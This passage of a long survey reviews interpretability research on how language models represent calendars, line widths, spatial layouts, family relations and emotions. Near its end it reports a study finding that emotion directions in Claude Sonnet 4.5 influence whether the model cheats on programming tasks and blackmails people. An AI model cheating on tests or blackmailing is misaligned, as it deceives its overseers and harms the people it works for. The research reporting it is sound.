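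Such shapes seem to be rare, or at least hard to find. The researchers looked by hand through about 500 groups in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral. The clearest cases in GPT-2 were weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, and in Mistral they found only weekdays and months.

In Mistral's circles of weekdays and months, "weekend" also fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. "Very early on Tuesday" moved the activation towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" moved it towards Wednesday. If the model represented the days as seven unrelated labels, there would be no meaningful positions between them, so these results are better evidence of an ordered representation than a probe's score alone.

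Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". They paired each day of the week with every offset from one to seven days, and each month with every offset from one to twelve months.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
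| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 also has the circles, but it did no better than guessing. The other two models were much better at months than at weekdays, and both failed when the same problems were written as plain arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

The researchers then edited the activations of Mistral and Llama at the name of the day or month. They fitted a probe that mapped the activation onto the circle, moved the point to a different day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, so that the activation identified the day only by its position on the circle. In the early layers, this edit shifted the models' outputs towards the new answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the results suggest that Mistral uses the angle to identify the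 day.

### Adding months in base ten

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, finds the answer by ordinary addition rather than by turning the circle as in the Friday example. Asked what month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

They first found that the model combines the two inputs in layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. Probes could find the circle of months at the word "August" throughout the model, but at the last token they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the inputs.

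They then copied part of the activation from one kind of problem into another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Transfers into month questions worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, made the model answer 14. Transfers from months to sums never made the model name a month, and they gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting those where the model wrote 114 instead of 14.

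The copied activation distinguished 3 from 15, even though both mean March. This is the most telling detail, because a model that was rotating a circle of twelve months would have put both numbers at the same point and lost the difference.

The method also shows where some mistakes come from. Llama often gives the wrong month for questions like "twenty months after October". The researchers took activations from month questions the model had answered wrongly and copied them into an addition problem. In 63% of cases, the model then produced the correct total, such as 30. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month, such as 30 into June.

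The model does the addition itself with circles based on the decimal system. One circle has ten positions, so 4, 14 and 24 share a point, and another has two, for odd and even numbers. Others have 5, 20, 50 and 100. Each circle narrows down the total, and together they pick out one number. The addition depends mostly on 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in layer 18. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, whereas setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. Almost all the neurons that the researchers identified as important for months, weekdays or hours were among the 28.

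Steering with these circles required multiplying their normal size by ten, so the model may also rely on something else. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they do not explain how the model converts the total into a month.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the name of the day, where the circle does identify the day and where the later study also found it. The later study undermines the inference that the shape of a representation reveals how the model calculates. If the model counts Monday as 1, it can solve "four days after Friday" as 5 + 4 = 9 and then convert 9 to Tuesday. The rotation also gives Tuesday, so nobody could tell from the answer which method the model used.

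### Years measured from the present

Language models may space years unevenly. *The Other Mind* (2025) tested how two closed models and ten open ones from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families judge the similarity of pairs of years. As the models got larger, they began to treat years far from about 2025 as closer together. The paper compares this to the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, which says that people notice relative differences more than absolute ones, so an extra kilogram is easier to notice in a two-kilogram bag than in a forty-kilogram one.

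For two years on the same side of 2025, a simple version of such a scale would be

distance = |log|y₁ − 2025| − log|y₂ − 2025||

The years 2005 and 2015 are 20 and 10 years from the reference point, so the distance between them is log 2, or 0.69. For 1825 and 1835, it is log(200/190), or 0.05. Both pairs are ten years apart, but the distance between the recent pair is about thirteen times as large.

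When the task used plain numbers instead of years, most models' judgements fitted an ordinary logarithmic scale, without the reference point near 2025. So the models were not simply treating years as four-digit numbers. They also tended to rate future years as more alike than past years.

*The Other Mind* takes this as a sign of a subjective sense of time like that of humans. It seems at least as likely that the pattern comes from how people write about different years. Writers often describe in detail how 2005 differed from 2015, much less often describe how 1825 differed from 1835, and have few specific facts to report about 2060. A model that learned how much people's descriptions of two years differ would probably produce a similar scale. The evenly spaced dates that a probe recovered from Llama-2 don't count against this explanation, because the researchers fitted the probe to the calendar.

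### Counting the characters in a line

Many emails, court rulings and source files break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next token in such a file, a model needs some idea of when the line is full. A person can see this on the page, but a model receives only a sequence of tokens. The tokens don't include a running count of the characters in the line, and the line width is rarely given in the text.

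*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. (Wes Gurnee also led the study of Llama-2's maps.) In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters long, and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten characters, counting its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

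For a larger test, they removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones to give line widths of 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

A linear probe on an early layer recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985, higher than any score for Llama-2's maps. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a curve that twists through six dimensions, which account for 95% of the variation among the averages, so the high R² doesn't mean that the model keeps the count along a single direction.

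The curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the activations stay roughly the same size. If the counts lay on a straight line, the model would need very large activations for long lines in order to separate 41 from 42 and still fit in 150. The model also rescales its activations between layers, which would squeeze the counts together again.

The researchers also found ten features that divide the curve into overlapping stretches. One responds when the line has about 35 to 55 characters, and another when it has about 45 to 65. The stretches get wider as the count rises, so the model is less precise about long lines. The researchers compare the features to place cells in mice, which each respond to a particular location.

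The curve also lets the model compare the count with the width of the line. An attention head does this by transforming the activations at two tokens and multiplying them. A high product makes the head draw information from the earlier token, which here is the line break at the end of a previous line. The activation at that line break encodes the previous line's width.

A flat circle with 2 degrees per character illustrates the idea. A count of 42 is at 84 degrees, and a width of 50 is at 100. If the head turns every count by 16 degrees and leaves the widths alone, the count of 42 lines up with the width of 50, and their dot product is cos 0°, or 1. A count of 20 moves to 56 degrees, and its dot product with the same width is cos 44°, or 0.72. The head therefore responds most strongly when 8 characters remain, and the same turn works for a count of 72 and a width of 80. If count and width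 were plain numbers, their product would keep growing with the count and would not peak at the end of the line.

Haiku's weights do much the same thing with the real curve. Before the head's transformation, the cosine between the vectors for a count and a width never exceeds about 0.25. Afterwards it reaches nearly 1, and it is highest when the width is slightly greater than the count. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

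One head isn't enough, because it can give nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses several heads, each turning the curve by a different amount, and their combined output distinguishes all the distances that matter. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary along directions almost at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary gave a position where the line should break a higher score than one where it shouldn't about 91% of the time.

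In the aluminium example, they also replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model started a new line. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to do this. Removing those dimensions made Haiku much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. They also found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the counting.

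This is probably the clearest case so far of a model working out a quantity that the text does not state. The head's own weights, learned by predicting text, line up the count with the width, so the result can't come from the probe's labels, as the result for countries on a map might. Still, the quantity is narrow. The researchers found similar curves for other ordered quantities, but as the months show, a similar curve doesn't mean that the model calculates in the same way.

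The team first used only probes and patching. They made little progress because they were probing for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly, such as a blend of position and line width. They found the right quantities only after tracing which features influenced the prediction.

### Objects above, below and behind

Describing where objects are in a room takes three dimensions, rather than the one needed for a character's position on a line. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small version of Llama 3.2 short descriptions of object layouts, such as a cup above a table and a book to the cup's left. Their dataset had 61 objects and six basic relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind.

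If the model had an internal space with three axes, opposite relations should point in opposite directions, and combined relations should be sums:

v(above and left) ≈ v(above) + v(left)

where each v is the average activation for descriptions with that relation. Probes identified the relations almost perfectly. After the researchers reduced the vectors to a few principal components, the sums matched the combined relations very closely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99.

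In the full activation space, however, the average was only 0.40, an angle of about 67 degrees. The principal components are the directions in which these relations differ most, so the geometry should be neatest there. The low match in the full space doesn't refute the finding, because a phrase such as "diagonally above and to the left" differs from "above" in wording as well as meaning. But the high figure describes only a small part of the activation, selected by the researchers, and interventions are needed to test whether the model relies on that part.

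The researchers asked the model where an object was and added the vector for one relation to the activation just before it answered. The answer matched the added relation in 74.3% of 600 trials. The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right" and 62% for "in front", but only 5% for "behind". The researchers suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it spans several tokens, but that does little to explain the much lower rate for "behind", which is a single word.

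Even when adding a vector for "above" right before the answer produced the right answer, it might simply have made that word more likely, without changing where the model represents the cup. The description had already used words like "above", and the test was whether the model's answer contained the right word. A better test would change the cup's represented position and ask about other relations that follow from it. If the cup is now to the left of the table, the model should also answer that the table is to the right of the cup, and that a lamp to the right of the table is to the right of the cup as well.

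### Layouts that take several steps

In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models three kinds of problem whose answers do not appear in the prompt. In the first, the model read a chain of relations, such as A is left of B and B is above C, and had to relate the first object to the last. In the second, it followed a series of turns and reported which way it was facing. In the third, it applied a list of movements, rotations and other changes to a point with given coordinates. Each problem had 2 to 10 steps, and the models had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning.

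The results below are for the English problems. R² is the best score of a linear probe for the relevant quantity at any layer.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: R² | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: accuracy | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of relations | 49% | 0.37 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Turns | 28% | about 0 | 2% | about 0 |
| Movements of a point | 62% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.39 |

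(Elsewhere the paper puts Qwen's R² for movements at about 0.25, so the figure of 0.40 is less certain than it looks.)

These scores are far below Tehenan and colleagues' near-perfect ones, but the probes in the two studies had different tasks. Detecting "above" in a sentence that contains the word is much easier than detecting the result of six steps. The comparison suggests that small models represent stated relations well and derived positions only roughly.

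Llama scored far below chance on multiple-choice questions, probably because it failed to answer in the required form. Yet a probe recovered the positions from Llama about as well as from Qwen, so whatever the cause of the low scores, decodable information was not enough to produce right answers.

The models did use some of this information. In the movement task, replacing Qwen's activations in layers 14 to 18 with those for a different position shifted its answers towards that position. Removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy on that task by 14.5%, while removing unrelated features had little effect. The researchers also report a 29% drop for turns, but this is hard to interpret because accuracy was already close to chance.

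An and colleagues conclude that the representations are fragmented, because the features for the three tasks overlapped by only 12 to 18%. They also conclude that the representations are only weakly connected to the final decision, because the probes' scores peak in the middle layers and fall sharply towards the end. The second argument is less convincing, because a model no longer needs the coordinates once it has computed its answer. They could disappear from the last layers even if the answer depended on them completely.

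They also found that many of the mistakes on the movement task were purely arithmetical. A model can follow "three to the right, then two to the left" by adding and subtracting numbers, perhaps with general mechanisms like the neurons that add months in Llama. Its success would then depend more on arithmetic than on any representation of space.

### Links between pairs

A model can also solve chains of relations without using positions. Qin and colleagues found that models mostly store the links in a family tree separately and join them only when a question requires it. Their method affects what one can conclude about space.

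The study tested 11 open models, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, in 14 settings. These covered family trees, orderings such as who is older than whom, networks in which one thing promotes or inhibits another, and groups of equivalent things. The larger models did about as well with random three-letter names as with ordinary ones, so their performance did not depend on training text about particular people.

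The main experiments combined activations from two prompts. In the first experiment, one prompt was about Alice, Beth and Carol, and the other described a similar family of Daisy, her daughter Eve, and Eve's daughter Fiona. The researchers took the activations from the prompt about Alice's family and replaced those at the first mention of Beth with those for Eve. The models then gave Eve Beth's place in the family. They answered that Eve's mother was Alice, and they treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although nothing in either prompt connected Carol and Eve. If the models had recorded "has mother Daisy" as a property of Eve, they should have answered that her mother was Daisy.

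It seems, then, that the models represent a person's role separately from the name. Qin and colleagues tested whether the two simply add up:

activation ≈ (part for the name) + (part for the role)

If so, the difference between a name's activations in two roles should be the same for every name. They measured this difference for one name, then took two names from another family and added it to the activations of one and subtracted it from those of the other. In most settings, the models then answered as though the two people had swapped roles.

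To test how the models combine family roles, the researchers compared the prompt "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Carol Alice's granddaughter, with "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", which makes her Alice's sister. They took the activations for the first prompt and replaced the part for Beth's daughter Carol with the same part from the second. If a model had already worked out Carol's relationship to Alice, it would now treat Carol as Alice's sister. It would still treat her as the granddaughter if it had stored only the link between Beth and Carol, because the link between Alice and Beth hadn't changed. The models generally answered that Carol was the granddaughter.

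However, some answers, mostly in family trees, shifted towards the second prompt, and a few matched it closely. So the models sometimes carry forward a record of earlier steps, but the researchers don't know why they do this for some questions and not others.

In a final experiment, they edited a small part of what the model stores about the names. Afterwards the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother, and no family tree allows both answers. If the model had derived both answers from a single map, one would expect the edit to change both.

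In these experiments, models come closer than in any others so far to meeting Gareth Evans's generality constraint, the requirement from the second section that concepts combine freely. The models could put an arbitrary name into any of the roles and draw the right conclusions, including for combinations that cannot have appeared in the training text. They did this without a general coordinate system. Even in the ordering tasks, where ages could easily be stored as positions on a single line, the models relied mainly on links.

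### A map of the Earth and a sense of direction

These results give little reason to expect Llama-2 to be good at spatial tasks in general just because it contains a map of the world. A model could store a latitude for Lisbon, follow a chain of relations by joining its links, and solve a movement problem by arithmetic, using a different representation for each. Qwen's near-random performance on left and right turns, a very basic spatial task, shows how uneven a model's spatial ability can be.

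Model size may explain some of the unevenness, because the models in the two layout studies had fewer than the roughly ten billion parameters that the tasks of Qin and colleagues required. Larger models may have more unified representations of space, or they may just be better at each task separately, and higher accuracy alone would not show which is true.

The month experiments tested reuse directly by moving an activation from a sum into a question about the calendar. None of these studies ran the equivalent test for space, which would use the direction that tracks the latitude of cities to edit the activations for a house whose kitchen is south of its study. If raising the kitchen's value along that direction made the model answer that the kitchen was north of the study, the model would be using the same representation of north for cities and rooms.

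## Emotion knowledge in earlier and open models

Researchers can check a model's latitude for Lisbon against an atlas, but they have no comparable reference for grief because psychologists disagree about what an emotion is. Each of the main theories implies something different about what a model that understood emotions would contain.

### Four theories of emotion

Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. On this view, each has its own mechanism in the brain and body, and people mostly use language to report the result afterwards. A model organized this way would have a separate component for each emotion, and removing the one for fear would leave anger intact. But the theory also gives a reason to expect little from a model trained only on text, because it has no access to the bodily mechanisms that distinguish the emotions.

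James Russell instead placed emotions on a plane of valence and arousal, where they roughly form a circle. Excitement is pleasant and agitated, while boredom is unpleasant and sluggish. If a model represents emotions this way, it should have two main directions for them, and researchers have found these in several models. But fear and anger lie close together on this plane, and in Russell's later work the two dimensions describe only one ingredient of an emotion.

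According to appraisal theory, which psychologists such as Richard Lazarus and Klaus Scherer developed, an emotion results from how a person evaluates a situation. Suppose Marta's brother died in a car crash. She might feel angry if another driver ran a red light, guilty if she was driving, and simply sad if nobody was to blame. All three emotions are unpleasant, but which one she feels depends on who was responsible. A model should therefore represent appraisals such as responsibility, and changing an appraisal should change the emotion the model infers.

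According to Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, anger has no fixed signature. One angry person shouts and another goes quiet, but both cases fall under a concept that people learn partly through language. *The role of language in emotion*, which takes a similar view, describes emotion words as the "glue" that holds such varied cases together. Consistent with this view, the brain-imaging study *More than labels* found information about emotion words across much of the brain while people judged whether the words were pleasant. On this theory, a model could learn emotion categories from language but would not be expected to have a single, uniform pattern for anger. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) accordingly argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the consistent, discrete emotion representations in Claude fit poorly with the variable ones in human brains.

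All four theories are about beings that have emotions, whereas a language model learns how people write about emotions. If most writers think of fear and anger as distinct, a model might have separate categories for them even if Ekman is wrong about the brain. Experiments on models can show which theory best describes what the models have learned, but they are poor evidence about which theory is true of people.

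### RoBERTa and 27 emotions

The 2023 study by Li and colleagues drew on three of these theories. They had RoBERTa judge whether Reddit comments expressed each of 27 emotions, such as admiration and surprise. The comments came from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,009 comments that 82 people had labelled.

The researchers did not write questions such as "Does this express grief?" They learned a prompt for each emotion instead. A prompt consisted of 100 lists of 768 numbers, which RoBERTa received before the comment as though they were words. Training adjusted these numbers to maximize

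P(correct "yes" or "no" | prompt, comment)

while RoBERTa's own weights stayed fixed. The accuracy on new comments ranged from 68.0% for realization to 96.4% for gratitude. It was higher for emotions on which the human labellers agreed more, with a correlation of 0.80.

Next, they gave RoBERTa each prompt without an accompanying comment and took the activity of 36,864 neurons as the model's representation of the emotion. Since the prompts did not need to contain emotion words, a neuron that responded to the grief prompt was not simply reacting to the word "grief".

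To interpret the neurons, they asked people to rate the emotions on 14 attributes. Two were valence and arousal. Six measured how well the emotion matched a typical happy, angry, sad, fearful, surprised or disgusted face. The other six were appraisals, including fairness, control and how expected the event was. The researchers then compared differences between emotions. Suppose a neuron's values are 0.9 for joy, 0.1 for grief and 0.2 for fear, and people rate their valence as 8, 2 and 2.5:

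| Pair | Difference in the neuron | Difference in valence |
|---|---|---|
| Joy and grief | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Joy and fear | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| Grief and fear | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The pairs come in the same order in both columns, so the neuron tracks valence perfectly in this small example. The actual comparison used all 351 pairs of emotions. Each of the 14 attributes significantly matched some neurons, and these neurons were spread through all the layers. The best-matching neurons mostly differed from one attribute to another.

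Li and colleagues then took one attribute at a time and set its best-matching neurons to zero while RoBERTa judged the comments. This reduced RoBERTa's accuracy more than zeroing the same number of random neurons, most clearly with 4,000 neurons, about one in nine. The difference was significant for 12 of the 14 attributes with at least some numbers of neurons. The exceptions were resemblance to a disgusted face and relevance to oneself, although both had matching neurons.

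In a separate experiment, 61 people judged how similar the emotions were. The attributes that mattered most to their judgements also tended to be the ones whose neurons were most important in RoBERTa, with an average correlation of 0.47. The reported p-value is below 10⁻¹⁵, but the calculation treats the 27 emotions as independent samples even though all of them use the same 14 human values. A single correlation of 0.47 over 14 points would give a p-value of about 0.09, so the match with people is suggestive at best. Arousal, one of the two dimensions of Russell's plane, did not significantly predict the human judgements.

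Li and colleagues conclude that language alone is enough, in principle, to learn to tell emotions apart, and that this supports the constructionist view. They add that language may not be the only way to learn this, and that their results cannot settle whether feelings themselves depend on language. Their conclusion is reasonable, but experiments on RoBERTa can support only the constructionist claim that language teaches emotion categories, not the claim that those categories shape what someone feels.

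The claim about language alone also has two problems. The prompts came from human labels, so some of the structure could have come from the labellers. For instance, if they often labelled the same comments as both "sadness" and "grief", the two prompts would probably end up similar. The researchers also tested the damage only on emotion tasks. Zeroing a ninth of the neurons might have harmed RoBERTa's understanding of the comments more generally, in a way that zeroing random neurons did not.

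### Changing who is responsible

Li and colleagues found neurons that matched appraisals but did not test whether changing an appraisal turns one emotion into another. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. They used 6,800 short accounts of events. The writers had labelled how they felt with one of 13 options, including "neutral", and had rated the events on appraisals such as pleasantness and responsibility. For example, "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" was labelled pride, and "A housemate came at me with a knife" was labelled fear.

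The researchers first looked for where ten open models, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, infer the emotion in an account. In all ten, probes at the last token stopped improving around the middle layers (layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B). Copying the output of attention from one account to another could transfer the emotion, and in the same Llama model this worked best around layers 9 to 11. Layer 9 was also the first at which the last token drew heavily on the emotionally important words. Attention seems to gather the emotional information in the middle of the network, and later layers seem mostly to carry it forward.

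However, the researchers analysed only accounts for which the model gave the same emotion as the writer. The label each probe had to predict was therefore also the word the model was about to produce, so the middle layers may just be where the model forms its answer. A control task with similar syntax but no emotion depended most on the final layers, which suggests that not every kind of answer is formed in the middle layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, had little success copying attention outputs between prompts, even across five layers at once. The location is therefore less certain than the agreement among ten models suggests.

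For the appraisals, Tak and colleagues fitted a direction to the writers' ratings of each one. These directions overlap, because people tend to rate certain things together. They therefore subtracted from each direction whatever the others could account for:

z = v − Pv

where v is the direction for one appraisal and Pv is the part of it that lies in the space spanned by the others. If pleasantness is (1, 0) and responsibility is (0.6, 0.8), the shared part of responsibility is (0.6, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8). Adding a multiple of this vector to an activation changes its responsibility score without moving it along the pleasantness direction.

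The researchers made these changes at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B. Increasing other people's responsibility made the model answer "anger" more often, and decreasing it produced more "guilt". Increasing pleasantness produced more joy and pride, and decreasing it produced more sadness, guilt and anger. Appraisal theory predicts these changes. When the researchers increased both pleasantness and other people's responsibility, the theory would favour joy over pride, because people are usually proud of what they have done themselves. A figure caption in the paper reports more joy in this case, but the main text reports that pride replaced joy.

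A simpler explanation for some of this is that angry writers usually blamed someone else, so a direction fitted to ratings of blame may partly be a direction for anger. The subtraction removes overlap with other appraisals but not with emotions. Consistent with this explanation, the appraisal and emotion directions were nearly perpendicular in the final layers, where changing the appraisals had no effect. But they overlapped most in the early layers, where the changes produced implausible emotions, so overlap can't be the whole explanation. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that the appraisals may only be correlated with the emotions, or may result from them. A useful further test would be to raise the other driver's responsibility for the crash in Marta's story and then ask the model who should apologize. If it named the driver, the change would have affected its understanding of the event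 as well as its choice of emotion word.

### Are there neurons for single emotions?

A separate group of neurons for each basic emotion would be the clearest support for something like Ekman's theory. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues reported a "sentiment neuron" in a network trained to generate reviews. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?* (2025), Lee, Lee and colleagues looked for similar neurons for Ekman's six emotions in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B.

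They used about 294,000 short dialogues that another language model had written to convey one emotion each. For every neuron, they calculated how often it was active for each emotion and divided these rates by their total, to get shares p₁ to p₆. They then computed the entropy

H = −Σ pₑ log pₑ

which is low when a neuron is active mostly for one emotion. A neuron that is active on 30% of the tokens in angry dialogues and 2% in each of the others has shares of 0.75 and five times 0.05, and an entropy of about 0.96. Equal shares would give 1.79. Lee and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

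This procedure will always find some neurons, since every network has a lowest 1%. Many of the selected neurons were also shared between emotions. In the 8B model, the sets for anger and disgust overlapped by 48%. The six sets contained 9,069 neurons, but 1% of that model's neurons is about 4,600, so the average selected neuron seems to have been counted for about two emotions. Happiness was more separate, overlapping with anger and disgust by only 4 to 8%.

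Switching off the neurons is a better test, and the results were mixed. In the 8B model, switching off the disgust neurons cut accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. But switching off the happiness neurons had almost no effect on accuracy on happiness, and accuracy on anger rose slightly without the anger neurons. In the 70B model, switching off the surprise neurons cut accuracy on surprise from 93.17% to 73.83%, while switching off the disgust neurons made almost no difference.

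When switching off emotion neurons doesn't lower accuracy, Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons compensate. This may be true, since networks are known to compensate in this way. But if a drop in accuracy is evidence for emotion neurons and no drop is evidence of compensation, no result could count against the existence of emotion neurons. Showing compensation would require finding the neurons that take over and switching them off too.

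Maheswaran and Desarkar found that which neurons are identified also depends on the text and the prompt. When they searched several datasets, they identified 100 to 200 emotion neurons in each layer, but only around 10 of these were the same across datasets. This is still more than expected by chance, since two random sets of 150 neurons would share only one or two in a layer of 14,336, the layer size in the largest models they tested. Some neurons appear to respond to particular emotions fairly consistently, but the evidence for a dedicated group behind each emotion is weak.

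### Explaining guilt without mentioning guilt

*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (July 2026) raises a more basic objection, that it is circular to explain a model's emotion labels using directions found from human emotion labels. For example, a researcher might use human labels of guilt to find a "guilt" direction in a model's activations, then use that direction to explain why the model labels Marta as guilty. Appraisals give a better explanation because they break guilt into responsibility and unpleasantness, but the reduction is only partial because unpleasantness is itself an emotional concept.

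Naming a direction does not explain what guilt is, as the objection says. But the experiments are also meant to show how a model gets from an account of an event to an answer, and the finding that attention gathers the relevant information in the middle layers is progress on that question. Appraisal theory's use of responsibility to explain the difference between guilt and sadness is not circular, because responsibility is not an emotional concept.

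*Semantic Primes* proposes to go further by using about 65 basic concepts, such as "want", "know", "do", "bad" and "not". They come from the linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard, who hold that these concepts cannot be defined in simpler terms and that every other concept can be defined by combining them. They define guilt roughly as "I did something bad", "I feel bad because of this", and a wish that it had not happened.

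The paper first tests whether models represent the primes, using pairs of sentences such as "The nurse wants to play the piano" and "The nurse played the piano". In four open models, linear probes detected 30 of the 32 primes tested. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes averaged 91% on new sentence templates, compared with 50% for random labels. This is good evidence that the models represent ordinary concepts such as wanting, but not yet that they represent emotions.

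The second test combines the directions for primes into a recipe, such as "I" plus "do" plus "bad" for guilt, and adds the result to Llama-3.2-1B's activations. The effect is the average change in the target emotion's logit, the score the model computes before converting scores into probabilities.

| Direction added | Average change in logit |
|---|---|
| Emotion itself | 9.80 |
| Recipe of primes | 3.73 |
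| Best single prime | 3.62 |
| Combination of appraisals | 2.11 |
| Best single appraisal | 1.29 |
| Random concept | 0.02 |

The primes beat the appraisals here, but one prime alone works almost as well as the whole recipe, which fits poorly with a theory that defines the emotion by the combination. The result also did not carry over to Gemma-2-9B, where the recipe changed the logit by only 0.02, and the test was uninformative for a third model.

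Other results in the paper count against the idea that emotion representations are built from primes in any simple way. A classifier given only the activations' scores on the 32 prime directions identified emotions with 86% accuracy, but one given scores on 32 random directions reached 82%. The paper acknowledges that the emotion direction is not a sum of prime directions, and suggests that the model uses up the primes in earlier layers while computing the emotion. This is possible, but the paper does not trace the computation.

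When given the definitions as text, the four models picked the right emotion out of 13 between 54% and 85% of the time, compared with 25% to 42% for descriptions based on appraisals. They also distinguished the definition of guilt from a similar one for shame. These results show that a model can recognize a definition, but not that it uses the definition when reading about Marta and the crash.

A final test is meant to show that primes cannot be broken down into simpler words. When asked to restate words in simpler terms, the models used fewer simpler words for primes than for other words. But "simpler" here meant more common, and primes such as "want" and "good" are already among the most common words in English. The comparison words matched the primes in length and word class but apparently not in frequency, so much of the difference may arise simply because few words are more common than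 the primes.

The circularity problem also applies here, because the definition of guilt contains "I feel bad", which is hardly less emotional than "unpleasant". The evidence so far suggests that models represent primes as concepts and that primes are a useful vocabulary for describing emotions to models, but it doesn't show that models build emotion concepts from them.

### Knowledge or sensitivity to words

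A model can sort angry text from happy text by detecting words such as "furious" and "delighted", without any knowledge of what makes people angry. The emotion-neuron results are the easiest to explain this way. Lee and colleagues' dialogues contained explicit emotional expressions, and the model had to choose among six emotion words. Switching off neurons that respond to words like "disgusting", or that make the answer "disgust" more likely, could reduce accuracy as much as removing knowledge of disgust.

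RoBERTa's results probably reflect both knowledge of emotions and recognition of telltale words. Its learned prompts did not rely on emotion words, but the comments probably often contained them. People usually express gratitude with some form of "thanks", which may explain why gratitude was the easiest emotion. Realization and relief have fewer such markers, and RoBERTa scored about 68% on both.

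The written accounts of events are better evidence of knowledge. The sentence about the cobbler doesn't mention pride, so a model has to know that people tend to be proud of what they make. On these accounts, the models in Tak and colleagues' study chose the writer's own emotion at least about 40% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing and 50% for human readers. The experiments on responsibility test more than this, because blame depends on who did what and not just on whether the text sounds pleasant. The definitions of guilt and shame also require a model to distinguish two unpleasant emotions, although they spell out much of what it needs to know.

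Even the results on written accounts depend partly on the choice of words. When Llama 3.2 1B could answer freely instead of choosing from the list, it rarely gave the writer's own label. But "pleased" would be a sensible answer for someone who had baked a good cobbler, so a different label doesn't always mean the model misunderstood the emotion.

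## Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Most experiments on RoBERTa and Llama asked the model to choose an emotion label, so they give little evidence about whether a model uses its emotion concepts for anything else. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues reported that directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also influence which tasks it prefers, whether it cheats on programming tasks, and whether it blackmails people.

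The study comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. Its researchers could therefore examine the activations of a large commercial model, but outsiders cannot easily check the results. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, a report on an outside attempt to repeat some of the work on an open model, criticizes Anthropic for releasing no code and studying only one model, whose weights are private. Claude, the subject of the study, also wrote the texts that define the emotions, named the clusters they fell into, and rated them for some of the analyses.

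### From stories to vectors

Claude wrote one-paragraph stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions. It wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, which makes 1,200 per emotion and about 205,000 in all. The topics included a rejected scholarship application, a neighbour's new fence and an eviction notice. Claude was told not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through the character's actions, thoughts, speech and bodily reactions.

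The researchers ran the stories through Claude and averaged the activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average over all the emotions. Because every emotion had stories on every topic, the topics should largely cancel out. For example, the "desperate" vector shouldn't simply respond to eviction notices, because Claude also wrote about calm and proud tenants who received one.

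The vectors still picked up some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran a principal component analysis on emotionally neutral conversations, identified the components that together accounted for half of the variation, and removed the part of each vector that lay along them. The main findings were much the same without this step. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

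In large collections of other documents, the passages that scored highest on each vector illustrated that vector's emotion. The vectors also raised the probability of words that fit the emotion, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for "desperate". They don't seem to have carried over plots from the stories. When the researchers asked Claude "What just happened?" while adding a vector, it answered that it had no context for the question and didn't invent any events.

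### Changing only the dose

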